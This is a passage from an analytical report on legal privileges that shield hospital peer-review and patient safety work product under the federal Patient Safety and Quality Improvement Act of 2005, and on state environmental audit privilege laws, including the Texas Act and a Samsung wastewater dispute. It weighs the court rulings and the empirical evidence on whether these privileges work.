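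Researchers could test the effect of Amendment 7 by comparing how often Florida's hospitals disciplined doctors before and after 2004 with the trend in states that kept their privileges. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because Congress passed a federal patient safety privilege in 2005.

### Do stronger protections lead to more discipline?

Scheutzow had already compared states in this way, using data from the 1990s. The 1986 Act set up the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential register that hospitals must check before they let a doctor practise. A hospital must file a report when it restricts a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days because of incompetence or misconduct, or when a doctor resigns to avoid an investigation. If legal protection makes committees more willing to act, hospitals in states with strong protection should file more reports.

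Researchers at the University of Washington grouped the states by the strength of their immunity, privilege and confidentiality laws, and by the penalty for failing to report discipline to state authorities. They compared the 3,328 disciplinary actions that hospitals had reported to the Data Bank over five years, adjusting for differences between the hospitals.

Benson and colleagues summarise the results for immunity and privilege as an unexpected negative effect, meaning that stronger protection went with fewer reports. Confidentiality laws made no difference. Elsewhere, however, they write that only a strong penalty for not reporting affected the number of reports. It is therefore safer to conclude that the study found no benefit from protection than that protection caused harm.

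Penalties seemed to increase reporting. California, New Jersey and West Virginia imposed substantial penalties, up to $10,000 in California. Hospitals in these states were 40% more likely to have reported at least one action than hospitals in states with no penalty. That came to about eleven more reports per hundred typical hospitals over the five years.

But New Jersey and West Virginia were also two of the three states that Scheutzow classified as having no privilege. California was the only state that combined a heavy penalty with a working privilege, so the effect of the penalty is hard to separate from that of the privilege. The states may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how aggressively their licensing boards worked.

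A more basic problem is that the study counted punishments. Scheutzow acknowledges that the best committee might notice a doctor's problems early and correct them with training, leaving nothing to report. Scheutzow assumed that more peer review would produce more reports, because reporting was so low compared with other signs of incompetence. The study could not test whether privileges made doctors speak more frankly in meetings or made patients safer.

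Hospitals can also discipline a doctor in ways that don't require a report. In a 1994 survey of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, about a fifth had increased their use of measures they didn't have to report, such as suspensions of less than 31 days. Before the Data Bank opened, officials and others expected hospitals to file 5,000 to 10,000 reports a year. Hospitals filed an average of 650 a year from 1990 to 2007, and nearly half of registered hospitals had never filed one.

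In 2002 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers asked hospitals to open their peer-review files so that it could estimate how many reports were missing. The hospitals refused, even though the firm offered them amnesty for any violations it found, and it abandoned the study. When hospitals keep these files secret, researchers have difficulty learning whether the secrecy works.

The judgments that the privilege protects may also be unreliable, a problem that candour alone cannot correct. Scheutzow cites a 1992 review of research which found that doctors assessing the quality of the same care agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

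### What hospitals learn from being sued

The argument for a privilege assumes that the threat of malpractice suits makes hospitals secretive. In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) asked people who manage legal risk and patient safety in hospitals whether it does. Schwartz interviewed 25 people at 15 hospitals, then surveyed more than 5,000 members of a national organisation of risk managers and received 413 replies. Schwartz then interviewed ten of those who replied.

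They agreed that hospitals used to hide errors for fear of being sued. But they said that hospitals had become more open in recent years, with patients and among staff, even though patients could still sue. Their reasons included laws requiring hospitals to tell patients about errors and evidence that apologizing reduced the cost of claims.

They also credited legal protection for internal discussions of error. Critics of peer-review privileges can cite Schwartz's finding that lawsuits and openness are compatible, but nearly all these hospitals already had a privilege when they became more open. The study therefore cannot show whether they would have become more open without one.

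Most respondents also said that lawsuits helped them find and fix problems. A legal complaint sometimes alerted a hospital to an error that nobody had reported internally, and sworn testimony brought out details that its own inquiry had missed. Some hospitals looked for patterns across many claims to identify troubled departments or procedures. Schwartz (2013) acknowledged in the *New York Times* that claims are a poor sample of errors, because few injured patients sue and payments may not reflect the merits of a case, but hospitals told Schwartz that they allowed for these limitations.

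Only about 8% of the risk managers replied to the survey, and those who took patient safety most seriously may have been the most likely to reply. The respondents were also describing their own work. Their accounts are good evidence that some hospitals learn from lawsuits, but they do not reliably show how many do, and they do not show that patients became safer as a result.

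## The federal privilege for patient safety work product

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals and other health care providers a privilege that applies in state and federal courts. In 1986, Congress had given peer reviewers immunity from damages but left their records open to discovery. To qualify for the 2005 privilege, a hospital normally has to prepare information for a patient safety organization (PSO), a body that collects accounts of errors from many providers and advises them on prevention. Judges have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the privilege covers documents that a hospital also had another reason to write.

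### Why Congress passed the Act

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health policy, published *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it called for a national system for reporting errors and learning from them. Some later estimates exceed 200,000 deaths a year, according to *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a study by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG).

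The Institute of Medicine distinguished reporting systems that hold hospitals accountable from those that help them learn, and warned that one system would struggle to do both. HHS's guidance document *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016) uses this distinction to explain the Act it is named after. In its account, Congress let regulators and courts continue to hold hospitals accountable with the records they could already obtain, and protected only the new information that hospitals would create voluntarily in order to learn.

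State peer-review privileges were a poor basis for such a system because they differ from state to state and often do not apply in federal cases, while a PSO may serve hospitals all over the country.

The bill's supporters promised that injured patients would lose nothing. Senator Mike Enzi, who chaired the committee responsible for it, said whatever plaintiffs' lawyers could already get would stay available. Senator Jim Jeffords, who had introduced the bill, said it left liability law as strong as before. Both promises depend on courts being able to tell new information from information that was already available, and most of the later litigation concerns documents that could be either.

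### From a medication error to the national database

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner, and the patient recovers after treatment. The nurse records the dose in the patient's chart and also describes the error in the hospital's patient safety evaluation system. This is the Act's name for the process by which a provider gathers and analyses information for a PSO, and in practice it is often a secure database with procedures for using it. The hospital's safety staff investigate and find that two strengths of the drug come in nearly identical vials.

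The hospital sends its account to a PSO it has a contract with. PSOs can be charities or businesses, and a health care provider can set up its own. They receive no federal money for this work. Health insurers, regulators and accrediting bodies cannot run them, so a PSO, like NASA in the aviation scheme, has no power to punish the people who report to it. The PSO compares the error with similar ones at other hospitals and might advise storing the two strengths on separate shelves.

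The PSO may send the report to the Network of Patient Safety Databases, which the Act created to find national patterns. A contractor hired by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the part of HHS that oversees PSOs, first removes identifying details. Neither AHRQ nor any other HHS agency sees the identifiable version. Hospitals can choose whether to work with a PSO, and PSOs can choose whether to contribute to the network.

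NASA protects pilots partly by destroying the record of who filed each report. In the medical scheme, the hospital keeps its own copy of the report, including names, so the people who wrote it depend on the courts to enforce the privilege.

### Three routes to protection

The Act calls the protected information patient safety work product. According to the definition in the U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 299b-21*, it can take almost any form, including data, memoranda, root cause analyses and spoken statements. Information can qualify in three ways:

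- A provider prepares it for reporting to a PSO and does report it.
- A PSO develops it in the course of its own safety work.
- It reveals the deliberations or analysis of a patient safety evaluation system, or the fact that someone reported through one.

The first two routes cover only information that could improve patient safety or the quality or outcomes of care. The third has no such condition and does not require the hospital to send anything to a PSO. Staff can therefore discuss whether to report an error, decide not to, and still claim the privilege for their discussion.

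The first route, read literally, would protect information only once the PSO had received it. HHS worried that hospitals would then rush to report everything, so its 2008 regulation protects information as soon as the hospital documents that it was collected within its evaluation system, provided the hospital intends to report it. Before reporting the information, the hospital can remove it from the system, note the date and use it for something else, such as a report to the state. The information then loses its protection.

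The Act also excludes from the privilege original records, such as a patient's chart and bills, and information that a hospital collects, develops or keeps separately from its evaluation system. Sending a copy of either to a PSO does not make it privileged, so the hospital with the damaged helicopter could not protect its maintenance log this way. In a similar example from HHS, an equipment log stays open to discovery, but a study of a possible malfunction, prepared for a PSO after a patient is hurt, may be protected.

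### What the privilege blocks

*42 U.S.C. § 299b-22* protects patient safety work product from subpoenas, discovery and public-records requests, and keeps it out of evidence. The privilege applies in civil, criminal and administrative cases at every level of government, and in disciplinary proceedings against doctors. Federal judges must recognise it because Congress enacted it.

The Act also makes work product confidential, and this duty binds the hospital itself. The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product in breach of the rules. A hospital that wants to release an identifiable review generally needs permission from every provider the review identifies, which limits the selective waiver that many state peer-review laws do not prevent.

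Both protections have exceptions. A criminal court may use work product if the judge first reads it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. An employee who says the hospital punished them for reporting an error in good faith can use work product when suing for reinstatement or back pay. A state-run hospital cannot claim the privilege unless the state has consented to such suits.

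The 2005 Act has no similar exception for an injured patient, however badly the patient needs the document. Judges can release a cockpit recording to a litigant who could not otherwise have a fair trial, but the Act does not let them release a root cause analysis for that reason.

Other exceptions relax confidentiality without waiving the privilege. A hospital may show work product to its accrediting body, to the Food and Drug Administration if it concerns a regulated product, or to researchers whose projects HHS has approved. The recipients must also keep it confidential. But anyone may release de-identified work product, which then loses both protections.

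The Act does not reduce anyone's liability or fines. A regulator or a patient can still use other evidence to prove a case.

### When the state requires the same information

By late 2014, 26 states and the District of Columbia had systems for reporting adverse events, meaning cases in which care harmed a patient. Medicare also requires hospitals to track such events. The 2005 Act does not change these duties. Hospitals would rather write one report for every purpose, but HHS explained in the Federal Register (2008), when it issued its regulation, that a hospital may have to repeat an analysis outside the protected system to meet them.

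In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the federal Act does not protect reports that state law requires. A patient had died after spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and the patient's estate asked for the incident report. The hospital replied that the only report was in its patient safety evaluation system. It had to rely on the federal Act because Kentucky did not then protect incident reports or peer-review documents in malpractice suits.

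No opinion in *Tibbs* won a majority, and the same court returned to the question in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016). It said that if a hospital meets its duties under state law with separate documents, a judge has no reason to review the contents of its evaluation system.

HHS issued its guidance in May 2016, partly in response to what it saw as abuse. Some providers seemed to be keeping legally required records only in their evaluation systems and then refusing to show them to regulators. Others seemed to be copying a required record into the system, destroying the original and claiming privilege for the copy. The guidance gives the example of an adverse-event form that the law requires a hospital to keep.

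| Where the hospital keeps the form | What the Act protects, according to HHS |
|---|---|
| Only outside the evaluation system | Nothing |
| The original outside and a copy inside | The copy, unless the outside version disappears while the hospital still has a duty to keep it |
| Only inside the evaluation system | Nothing; HHS calls this a misuse of the system |
| The original outside, with staff extracting details for analysis inside | The analysis and the extracted details, but not the form |

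HHS admitted that the second row differs from its position in 2007, when it indicated that a copy in the system stayed protected even if the original was gone.

A chart elsewhere in the guidance caused more trouble. Under the chart, information could qualify as patient safety work product if it is not required for any other purpose and the hospital prepares it "solely for reporting to a PSO". For instance, a witness's written account could be protected if the hospital asks for it on the PSO's behalf, but not if the hospital wants it for managing legal claims.

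A strict reading of "solely" would exclude far more than state-mandated reports from the privilege. A hospital that learns about look-alike vials will want to retrain its nurses and rearrange its shelves as well as inform its PSO. If hospitals lost the privilege because of those other purposes, they would have a reason not to act on their own analyses. But without some limit, a hospital could route all its internal paperwork through the evaluation system and call it work product.

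### Florida patients and a fired doctor

Florida's Supreme Court gave states broad control over the privilege in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). A malpractice plaintiff requested a hospital's reports of adverse incidents, which Amendment 7 to the state constitution entitles patients to see. The hospital argued the reports were patient safety work product. The court held that a duty to disclose records to patients is among the state recordkeeping obligations the Act preserves, so the reports had never been work product.

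The federal privilege applies "notwithstanding" any state law, so it would normally override a state right of access. The Florida court avoided that conflict by deciding that the reports fell outside the definition. Under its reasoning, any state could limit the federal privilege by giving patients a right to such reports. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review either *Tibbs* or *Charles*.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued a decision more favorable to hospitals in *In re Baycare Medical Group, Inc* (2024). BayCare, a hospital group in Florida, had dismissed a doctor, Tara Loux, after surgical errors. She sued for employment discrimination and asked for documents about colleagues who had also made errors but kept their jobs.

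BayCare kept the documents in its evaluation system. When a complaint raised a safety concern, staff entered it in a referral log and a coordinator opened a "quality file", which described the event and often included department heads' opinions of the care. The coordinator then judged whether the matter was serious enough to pass to the department that reports to a PSO. BayCare wrote separate documents for the state, including the reports that Florida requires within fifteen days of certain serious injuries. But it conceded that several of its teams also used the database for other purposes, such as peer review and managing legal risk.

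The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce the files because they had a dual purpose. The appeals court told the judge to reconsider. BayCare relied on the third route to the privilege, which covers deliberations and analysis, and the court found no "sole purpose" requirement in the text. A judge should instead ask whether a document reveals the deliberations or analysis of the evaluation system, and whether it falls within an exclusion, such as the one for information kept separately. The court gave little weight to the 2016 guidance because, unlike the 2008 regulation, it is not law. When HHS issued that regulation, it said a hospital may use its work product internally for any purpose, including discipline.

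The argument from the text is stronger than the argument from the regulation. A hospital could write a document solely for a PSO and later use it to discipline a doctor, so permission for the later use does not settle the purposes for which the hospital may write the document. The ruling leaves room for argument about the first route, which covers information that a provider prepares "for reporting" to a PSO and so makes purpose relevant. In *McGehee v. Farber*, the North Carolina malpractice case, the court applied that route, and purpose decided the dispute over the incident report.

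The ruling meant that Loux might be unable to get proof of unequal treatment. In 2007 the Eleventh Circuit had refused to recognise a peer-review privilege in a federal civil rights case, but in that case it was free to weigh the litigant's needs against the hospital's. In Loux's case, it held that Congress had already weighed those needs in the 2005 Act. It noted that Loux could still question the decision-makers, and that BayCare might waive the privilege if it used the files to justify treating her differently. It did not rule that any particular file was privileged.

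The decision also allows a hospital to keep a quality file secret without sending it to a PSO. Staff need to be able to discuss which errors to report, but Congress offered the privilege so that hospitals would share what they learned. Under the decision, a hospital that seldom forwards anything gets much the same secrecy for its discussions as one that reports regularly.

### One fall and two documents

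Marietta Jones entered Baptist Health Paducah, a Kentucky hospital, on May 2, 2022, with symptoms of liver disease. She fell while walking to the bathroom with one caregiver beside her. The next day staff found that she had broken her hip, and she had surgery the day after that. Her illness had affected her mental state, so she does not remember the fall. According to the trial court, her medical record did not show where or how she fell.

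Jones sued the hospital for negligence and asked for its incident reports. The hospital had an eight-page incident report and a forty-page root cause analysis, and it claimed the federal privilege and Kentucky's peer-review privilege for both. The trial judge ordered it to produce the whole incident report and the factual parts of the root cause analysis. An appeals court agreed about the incident report but protected all of the analysis. The Supreme Court of Kentucky upheld that result in December 2025 in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*.

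The root cause analysis qualified by the first route. The hospital's director of patient safety swore that staff had prepared it for a PSO and sent it to that PSO, and that it examined how care was delivered and suggested improvements. The court then refused to separate the facts from the opinions. The Act protects "reports" and "analyses", and has no exception for factual passages or for litigants who need the facts.

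The same director swore that the incident report was also for the PSO, and that the hospital had sent it there. The court looked instead at the hospital's other reasons for writing it. A state regulation requires hospitals to have effective procedures for tracking incidents, and this hospital's policy on falls required nurses to complete a report before the end of the shift. The report was dated the day of the fall, and the hospital's own list of withheld documents described it as a record of the circumstances.

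The hospital objected that the regulation did not cover falls, because it mentions only drug and transfusion reactions and medication errors. The court read these as examples rather than a complete list. It also rejected the claim of state privilege. That privilege covers later reviews of how staff performed, but the incident report was an immediate description of events and had triggered the review.

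Jones can therefore read what staff wrote on the day she fell, question the caregiver under oath, and send the hospital written questions. She cannot read the hospital's explanation of the fall or its ideas for preventing another. If the caregiver told the reviewers something that is missing from the incident report and has since forgotten it, Jones cannot obtain that account, even though it is factual.

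The hospital might have kept more from her if it had written its paperwork differently. The state regulation requires tracking procedures but does not prescribe an eight-page form. Another hospital could give nurses a short form for the state and a longer one for the PSO. HHS recommends keeping two systems, and hospitals that do are better protected under *Clouse*. Using two systems makes the privilege more predictable, but nurses may have to describe the same fall twice, and a hospital that follows its lawyers' advice will put as little as possible in the version a patient can obtain.

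The federal privilege does not always protect a root cause analysis. Maine requires hospitals to send the state an analysis of their most serious events. An analysis written for that purpose is not patient safety work product under HHS's guidance, although Maine's own law makes it confidential and privileged. Hospitals must also show that an analysis meets the Act's definition. In *Ungurian v. Beyzman* (2020), a Pennsylvania appeals court ordered a hospital to hand over its root cause analysis because the hospital had not done so.

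### What hospitals say about PSOs

More than half of general hospitals worked with a PSO by 2018, according to HHS OIG, which surveyed a random sample of 600 and received 474 responses. Nearly all the hospitals that worked with a PSO found the relationship valuable, and 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent later harm.

These answers show that hospitals like the service. They are weaker evidence about the privilege, because PSOs also give hospitals expert analysis and comparisons with other hospitals, and the survey's headline figures do not separate these benefits from legal protection. The inspector general also did not check whether the feedback had prevented any harm.

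Nearly all the hospitals that did not participate said that a patient safety organization (PSO) would duplicate other safety efforts, a reason that had little to do with litigation. About a quarter of participating hospitals found the uncertainty over legal protection challenging.

HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) puts more emphasis on that uncertainty. Some interviewees said that the privilege had encouraged hospitals to join PSOs. Others said that conflicting rulings in state courts made hospitals reluctant to share information, and that some avoided PSOs altogether. State inspectors working for Medicare had asked some hospitals for protected documents, which left the hospitals unsure how to follow both Medicare's rules and those governing the privilege. Patient advocates, by contrast, worried that hospitals might be reporting events to PSOs just to hide them from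 families. The inspector general spoke to only four hospitals, five PSOs and a handful of experts, and did not verify everything they said. The interviews show that these concerns exist, but not how many errors go unreported because of them.

### The national database

The database has been a disappointment. AHRQ expected it to be ready for hospitals' data by February 2011, but in 2017 the contractor had still released nothing to it, because removing the identifying details had also removed much of what made the reports useful. AHRQ opened the public website in June 2019, almost fourteen years after Congress passed the Act.

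Only 3 to 13 PSOs sent data to the database each year from 2010 to 2022. The database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one PSO told HHS OIG that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Of the 108 PSOs in 2023, 44 told AHRQ that they worked with hospitals, and only 3 of those 44 had sent anything to the database in 2022.

This is partly because some hospitals fear that HHS, which pays them through Medicare, will see the reports and punish them, although the law and the contractor's role are meant to prevent that. The other problems are practical, and a stronger privilege would not solve them. The database accepts only reports that follow AHRQ's standard definitions, the Common Formats, and about half of the PSOs that work with hospitals do not use them. Of the five PSOs interviewed, four had altered the formats and one did not use them at all. Converting the data costs money, and PSOs told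 the inspector general that they get little back beyond broad trends.

PSOs that serve many hospitals can still learn from them without the national database. In 2023, the median PSO working with hospitals served 47, and the largest served 946. The inspector general accepted that PSOs had helped individual hospitals and health systems, but concluded that the programme "has fallen short" nationally. AHRQ agreed to all the recommendations but disputed the finding that the programme was poorly coordinated with other safety work.

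### Patient harm since 2008

The inspector general's reviews found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered some harm from their care in 2008, the year PSOs began operating, and 25% did in 2018. The privilege did not make hospitals much safer within ten years.

Hospitals have become better at noticing harm, though some of the improvement may come from counting more sources. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) compares two reports by the HHS inspector general, which found that hospitals had missed 86% of harmful events in the 2012 report and 49% in the 2025 one. The drop is roughly consistent with staff having become less afraid to report. But the 2012 report looked at incident reporting systems, while the 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also counted events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance.

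The 49% figure also shows a limit on what any privilege can achieve. Most hospitals in that review said they worked with a PSO, but they could not tell it about events they had not noticed.

Neither trend shows what would have happened without the Act. The privilege became available nationwide at once, so there are no states without it to compare against. Over the same period, hospitals adopted electronic records and Medicare began cutting payments to hospitals with high rates of certain injuries. Without the privilege, harm might have risen, or it might have fallen by the same small amount. Comparing hospitals that use PSOs with those that do not would be little better, because hospitals that already care more about safety are probably more likely to join one.

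The court rulings offer a better comparison. *Tibbs* weakened the privilege in Kentucky in 2014, and *Charles* did the same in Florida in 2017. If the privilege makes staff more willing to report, hospitals in those states should have sent fewer or less detailed reports to their PSOs afterwards, compared with hospitals elsewhere. PSOs hold the necessary data, and the Act lets them share it for approved research. The inspector general asked the National Institutes of Health to search for studies of the programme's value and received few results. Even a clear drop in reporting would show only that the privilege affects what hospitals tell their PSOs. To find out whether patients were worse off, researchers would also have to measure harm in both groups of states by reviewing medical charts, the method the inspector general used.

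## State privilege and immunity laws for environmental audits

In an environmental audit, a firm or someone it hires systematically reviews the firm's compliance with environmental law. About twenty American states give the resulting report an evidentiary privilege, and many of them also waive penalties for violations that the firm discloses and corrects. Medical peer-review privileges mainly keep records from patients and their lawyers, but the audit privilege also keeps audit reports from the state agency that enforces the law, so it can affect whether the state learns of a violation.

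### How the laws spread

Pollution law became more complex in the 1980s and more dangerous for managers. Hester lists large verdicts in toxic-exposure suits, more prosecutions, heavier criminal penalties and crimes that required less proof of intent. A report that recorded a violation could therefore help both a prosecutor and a neighbour's lawyer, and courts offered such reports little certain protection. Stensvaag writes in *The Fine Print of State Environmental Audit Privileges* that most writers who favoured confidentiality concluded that only a statute would persuade firms to audit widely.

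Privilege bills nearly passed in Arizona in 1989 and Colorado in 1990, despite objections from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Oregon enacted the first privilege law in July 1993. Four states followed in 1994, nine in 1995 and six in 1996. In 1997, Alaska's legislature overrode its governor's veto to pass one. Two bills to create a federal privilege failed in Congress.

Hester, citing an archived EPA list, reports that 27 states have enacted privilege or immunity statutes, while slides from the State of Connecticut give the number as 26. Hester names 26 statutes, but five of them lapsed, were repealed or never took effect.

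| Status in 2022 | States |
|---|---|
| Statute standing (21) | Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, Nebraska, Nevada, New Jersey, Ohio, Oregon, South Carolina, South Dakota, Texas, Utah, Virginia, Wyoming |
| Statute lapsed or repealed (4) | Idaho (1997), Montana (2001), New Hampshire (2003), Illinois (2005) |
| Statute never took effect (1) | Arizona, whose legislature did not fund the programme |
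| Agency rules instead of a statute (1) | Oklahoma |

Another 19 states have policies, which an agency can change without going back to the legislature.

Not all of the 21 surviving statutes create a privilege. South Dakota's leaves audit results open to discovery, according to *EPA's Audit Policy and State Audit-Privilege Laws* (Grayson and Riewer, 1997). The statute stops state regulators from asking for voluntary audit reports and generally bars penalties for violations that a firm discloses within 30 days of finding them. Stensvaag's study of 19 privilege statutes omits the South Dakota and New Jersey laws, though both date from 1996, so probably 19 or 20 states have a true privilege.

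Oregon's law grants a privilege but no immunity, and Indiana and Kentucky copied that approach. Colorado added immunity in 1994. Its law exempts a firm from civil and administrative penalties, and from criminal penalties for negligence, if the firm promptly discloses the violation, cooperates with the authorities and corrects the problem within two years of the audit. Michigan, Texas and Idaho adopted similar or broader immunity.

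### An audit under the Texas Act

Texas passed its law in 1995 and moved it into its Health and Safety Code in 2017 as the *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2017). Suppose a chemical plant near Houston suspects that its storage tanks are leaking more vapour than its permit allows.

The plant's operator first writes to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator. Under section 1101.154 of the Texas Health and Safety Code, the operator can earn immunity only if it gives notice before the audit begins. The notice must state which part of the plant it will audit, when the audit will start and the audit's general scope. TCEQ files these notices as public documents, so a neighbour can learn that an audit is planned but not its findings. A company that audits a plant before buying it doesn't have to give notice.

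The plant then has six months to finish the audit, unless the agency approves an extension. Its auditors measure the vapour, photograph worn seals and recommend replacements. All of this can go into the privileged report, which under section 1101.051 may contain photographs, laboratory results, legal analyses and computer records. Each document should carry a privilege label, but the plant keeps its protection if someone forgets to add one.

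Section 1101.101 protects the report from discovery and keeps it out of evidence in civil suits and administrative proceedings. It also forbids state employees to request, review or use the report during an inspection. An auditor who saw vapour escaping may testify about it, but nobody can force the auditor to discuss how the team prepared the report. Under section 1101.103, the plant does not waive the privilege by showing the report to its employees, lawyers and directors so that they can fix the problem.

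The plant can claim the privilege, but not immunity, without telling TCEQ about the leak. To get immunity, it must disclose a confirmed violation, not a suspected one, before the agency finds it, according to Mondaq's *Preparing for a Wave of Citizen Suits in Texas*. The plant must then replace the seals. TCEQ's *Annual Enforcement Report FY 2025* (2025) states that the agency makes sure firms correct every violation they disclose. If the plant meets the conditions, it pays no civil or administrative fine. TCEQ can still order repairs, because the Act's definition of a penalty, reproduced in a bill before the Texas Legislature, excludes technical and remedial orders.

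A plant operator who discovers and repairs a leak can therefore keep the audit report private and tell the state nothing. If TCEQ later learns of the leak from another source, the operator may have to pay a fine. Whether the operator discloses the leak to gain immunity depends largely on how likely they think TCEQ is to find out.

### What the Texas figures count

TCEQ received 2,421 audit notices and 839 disclosures of violations in 2019, according to Hester. Slides by Mills-Jurach, an assistant director at the agency, give more recent counts of disclosures:

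| Fiscal year | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,875 |
| 2021 | 1,108 |
| 2022 | 1,269 |
| 2023 | 1,888 |
| 2024 | 1,828 |

TCEQ reports that disclosures were high again in the fiscal year ending in August 2025. If Hester and Mills-Jurach are counting the same thing, disclosures more than doubled from 2019 to 2020 and have stayed above the 2019 level.

A few companies can change these totals substantially. TCEQ attributes the rise in notices in fiscal 2024 to two companies that each listed more than 500 sites. According to TCEQ's *Annual Enforcement Report FY 2023* (2023), about 80% of an increase two years earlier came from the oil and gas industry, particularly in the Permian Basin. Disclosures tend to rise the year after notices do, as companies finish their audits.

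Inspections and record reviews still find far more violations than companies disclose. In fiscal 2024, TCEQ issued 15,235 notices of violation, about eight for every disclosure. The totals do not show how many of the disclosing firms would have done the same audits without the Act.

### Exceptions in the fine print

The most important exception covers data that the law already requires. In Texas, section 1101.102 excludes from the privilege anything that federal or state environmental law requires a firm to collect, keep or report. It also excludes the regulator's own observations and samples, and information from a source that took no part in preparing the audit report. The Houston plant's compulsory emissions records are therefore not privileged, like the maintenance log of the hospital's helicopter.

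Stensvaag points out that this exception could destroy the privilege if regulators expanded the list of required information. An agency that wanted to see a certain kind of audit data could require firms to collect it. Texas anticipated this by forbidding regulators to adopt any rule or impose any condition that circumvents the Act's purpose.

A firm can also lose the privilege by failing to act on what it finds. Under section 1101.104, a judge or hearings official can order disclosure of any part of a report that shows a violation, unless the firm promptly began to correct it and pursued the work with reasonable diligence. The federal patient safety privilege has no such condition, so a hospital can ignore its own root cause analysis and still keep it secret. The Texas rule serves the public better because it stops a firm from using the privilege to hide a hazard it has chosen not to fix.

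A firm can lose the privilege if it fails to act on an audit's findings, but this condition is difficult to enforce because the party that wants the report has to prove the failure, usually without having seen what the firm knew. State laws commonly let a judge read the report in private. ALEC's *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, also requires the firm to show first that it responded promptly to what the audit found, if the other side offers evidence of a violation.

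Texas and Oregon also deny the privilege to a firm that claims it for a fraudulent purpose. Oregon's law does not define that phrase, but Grayson and Riewer expect the exception to apply to a firm that used an audit to help commit acts it knew were criminal or fraudulent. An Oregon prosecutor can also obtain an audit report by showing a compelling need for information that is not available elsewhere. Stensvaag found further exceptions in some states' laws, including exceptions for substantial threats to public health or the environment and for workers' compensation cases.

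The statutes also vary in how clearly they define who can claim the privilege and for which reviews. Stensvaag considers 13 of the 19 reasonably clear. Illinois, Indiana, Michigan and Mississippi used open-ended language that covered too much. Oregon and Arkansas relied on odd cross-references to other laws, which covered too much in some respects and too little in others. A company that carried out the same audit at plants in several states could therefore have a privileged report in only some of them.

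Under ALEC's model, a firm that discloses a violation is presumed immune, but the state can rebut that presumption by proving that the violation was intentional or that the firm did not fully correct it. States that adopt the model can also add exceptions for significant harm and for firms that gained a significant economic advantage.

### Samsung's wastewater reports

A Texas dispute that reached an appeals court in 2025 concerns what counts as a voluntary audit. In an appeal brief dated December 2, Samsung Austin Semiconductor (2025) says it discovered a slow wastewater leak at its Austin plant in January 2022 and told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) the same evening. According to the brief, the company repaired a pump and hired a consultancy, Arcadis, to study the affected area. TCEQ asked for information during its investigation, so in March Samsung sent it one of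 the consultancy's reports and a draft of another. TCEQ attached both to its findings, and in June a reporter requested them under the state's public-records law.

The Texas attorney general ruled that TCEQ had to release the reports. State rules require a firm to respond reasonably to a spill, and the attorney general argued that studies made as part of that response are not voluntary. The attorney general also argued that Samsung had waived any privilege, partly because it sent its letter asserting confidentiality three months after the reports. Samsung replied that no law required these particular studies, that the Act recognises only an express waiver, and that its original email and the documents were marked confidential. The trial court ruled for the attorney general, and Samsung appealed.

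If the attorney general's reading prevails, a Texas firm's privilege will be more secure for a routine audit than for a study of a spill. In *Dowling*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to reviews held after an accident. The attorney general's reading would also give firms a reason to do only the minimum the spill rules require, or to withhold any further studies from the regulator.

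Samsung began its investigation at once, under its own company policy, and kept studying the area for two years, even though the attorney general ruled against it early in that period. This is evidence against the suggestion in its brief that companies would have no reason to investigate if they had to publish their findings. The evidence is imperfect because a court order kept the first reports private in the meantime.

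### EPA's objections and the states' replies

EPA encourages firms to audit themselves but has always opposed giving the results a privilege. Grayson and Riewer summarise the objections it published in 1995. EPA argued that a privilege invites secrecy and that nobody had shown firms needed one. It expected firms to try to extend the privilege to any evidence needed to prove a violation, and courts to spend time deciding what it covered. EPA thought its offer to reduce penalties made a privilege unnecessary. It also noted that prosecutors and public interest groups opposed one.

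Public access to information matters more in environmental law than in aviation or medicine because federal statutes let citizens sue polluters. If a privilege applies to citizens as well as regulators, neither can use the privileged material as evidence.

ALEC made the states' case in findings it drafted for legislatures to adopt. It asserted that environmental protection depends mainly on voluntary compliance, that regular self-evaluation is the most effective way to achieve compliance, and that firms will evaluate themselves more if the law limits how others can use the results. Supporters can add that the state gives up little under these laws, since a firm must still correct its violations and hand over all the data the law requires. Grayson and Riewer urged EPA to let the states show whether their laws improved compliance.

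Hester acknowledges that neither EPA nor the states had much evidence. EPA's point about firms claiming the privilege too broadly is the easiest to support, because hospitals have made similar claims for incident reports under the patient safety privilege. The states' best reply is that an agency seldom loses anything when a firm withholds an audit it would not have done without the privilege, but this does not apply to firms that would have audited anyway.

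### EPA's power over state programmes

EPA had leverage over the states even if it did not win this argument. Federal law allows states to run many of the main pollution programmes, including permits for discharges into rivers and rules on hazardous waste, but a state must first show that it has enough power to enforce them. A state law that rules out fines or allows evidence to be withheld could make that power inadequate, and EPA could then refuse to approve the state's programme.

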